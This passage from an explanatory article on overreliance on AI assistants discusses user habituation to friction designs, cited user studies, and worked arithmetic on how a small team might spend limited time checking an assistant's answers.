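People may also get used to a useful interruption. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused far fewer planted dangerous commands late in a session than early in one. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people for 28 days as they used a personalised AI tool to encourage exercise. Participants reported getting used to the tool, but their progress levelled off after an early rise rather than disappearing. Exercise is a distant comparison, so the study mainly shows why a warning that works on the first day needs to be tested again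 a month later.

Another problem with friction is that people avoid it. An analysis of more than 100 studies, described in Communications of the ACM, found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tried six kinds of friction with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One required users to draft their own reply before seeing the chatbot's, and another required them to hold down four keys to read the answer.

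All six designs made the work slower and more demanding, but also made people feel the writing was more their own. The same restriction helped some people and obstructed others, depending on how they worked. Chen and Gero had to block users from padding short prompts with repeated words, and they rejected other designs because users could easily bypass them. Outside an experiment, a user can often turn the feature off or open another chatbot. Users are therefore more likely to keep friction that appears rarely, on answers where they can see why it matters.

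### When distrust costs more than it saves

An intervention can reduce overreliance and still make decisions worse. Suppose the analyst and her assistant disagree on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 20. She accepts 16 of its 20 right answers and rejects 4 of its 10 wrong ones, so she gets 16 + 4 = 20 questions right. After a strong warning, she accepts only 12 of the right answers and rejects 7 of the wrong ones. The warning halves the number of wrong answers she accepts, from 6 to 3, but she now gets only 12 + 7 = 19 questions right.

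Similarly, in the city-photograph experiments, telling people that an AI was overconfident made them reject more of its correct answers. Anyone testing an intervention should therefore count the correct answers that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

### Five hours of checking for a small team

Suppose a small team receives 300 answers a week, of which 10% are wrong. Checking an answer takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. A missed error wastes four hours if it is in one of 60 answers, and half an hour if it is in one of the other 240.

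Checking everything would take 25 hours and avoid 28.8 hours of rework, a net saving of 3.8 hours. Checking only the 60 answers where an error would cause a lot of rework would take 5 hours and avoid 19.2, a net saving of 14.2. The team doesn't have time to check everything, but in this case it would gain little by doing so.

The table compares ways to spend those five hours.

| Use of the time | Errors caught by checking | Rework avoided by checking |
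|---|---|---|
| 60 answers chosen at random | 4.8 | 5.8 hours |
| The 60 answers with the lowest stated confidence | 9.8 | 11.8 hours |
| The 60 most costly answers | 4.8 | 19.2 hours |
| 45 costly answers, plus 15 chosen at random from the rest | 4.8 | 15.2 hours |
| A ten-second pause on every answer, plus 50 costly answers | 4.0 | 16.0 hours |

The second row assumes that the assistant's confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as it did for Damani and colleagues' model on its familiar task, that confidence is unrelated to cost, and that confidence has bell-shaped distributions. If the assistant stated 98% confidence on everything, choosing by confidence would be no better than choosing at random.

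The pauses take 50 minutes in total, enough time for ten checks. They would have to prevent another 3.2 hours of rework a week, or about one costly error, to match checking all 60 costly answers. That is possible, but nobody has tested whether a pause still works after months.

Answering first is harder to justify. If the team spent three minutes drafting its own answer to each of the 60 costly questions, it would have time for only 24 checks. Those checks would leave about four costly errors, and drafting would have to prevent nearly three of them to be worth the time. In the meal experiment, forcing cut the share of people who followed wrong advice by only a quarter. Answering first makes more sense for judgements that nobody can look up, or for keeping skills in practice.

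The 15 random checks add about four hours of avoidable rework to the team's week, but they protect it against misjudging the answers it normally skips. If 30% of the routine answers were wrong, the team would lose 36 hours a week on them without knowing why. The random checks would find three or four errors a week instead of about one, and the team would learn that routine answers were worth checking. Once it has a reliable estimate, the team could cut the random checks to five a week, then increase them again after a model update or a change in the work.

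With little effort, the team could also ask the assistant for page references, keep opinions out of its memory and let everyone see who has checked what. In Biswas's simulation, visible checking reversed the decline. Rewarding accuracy may also help a little, as it did in the film experiments. The team should fix the number of random checks in advance and have someone else choose which answers to check. Otherwise, as people come to trust the assistant more, they will think they need fewer checks.
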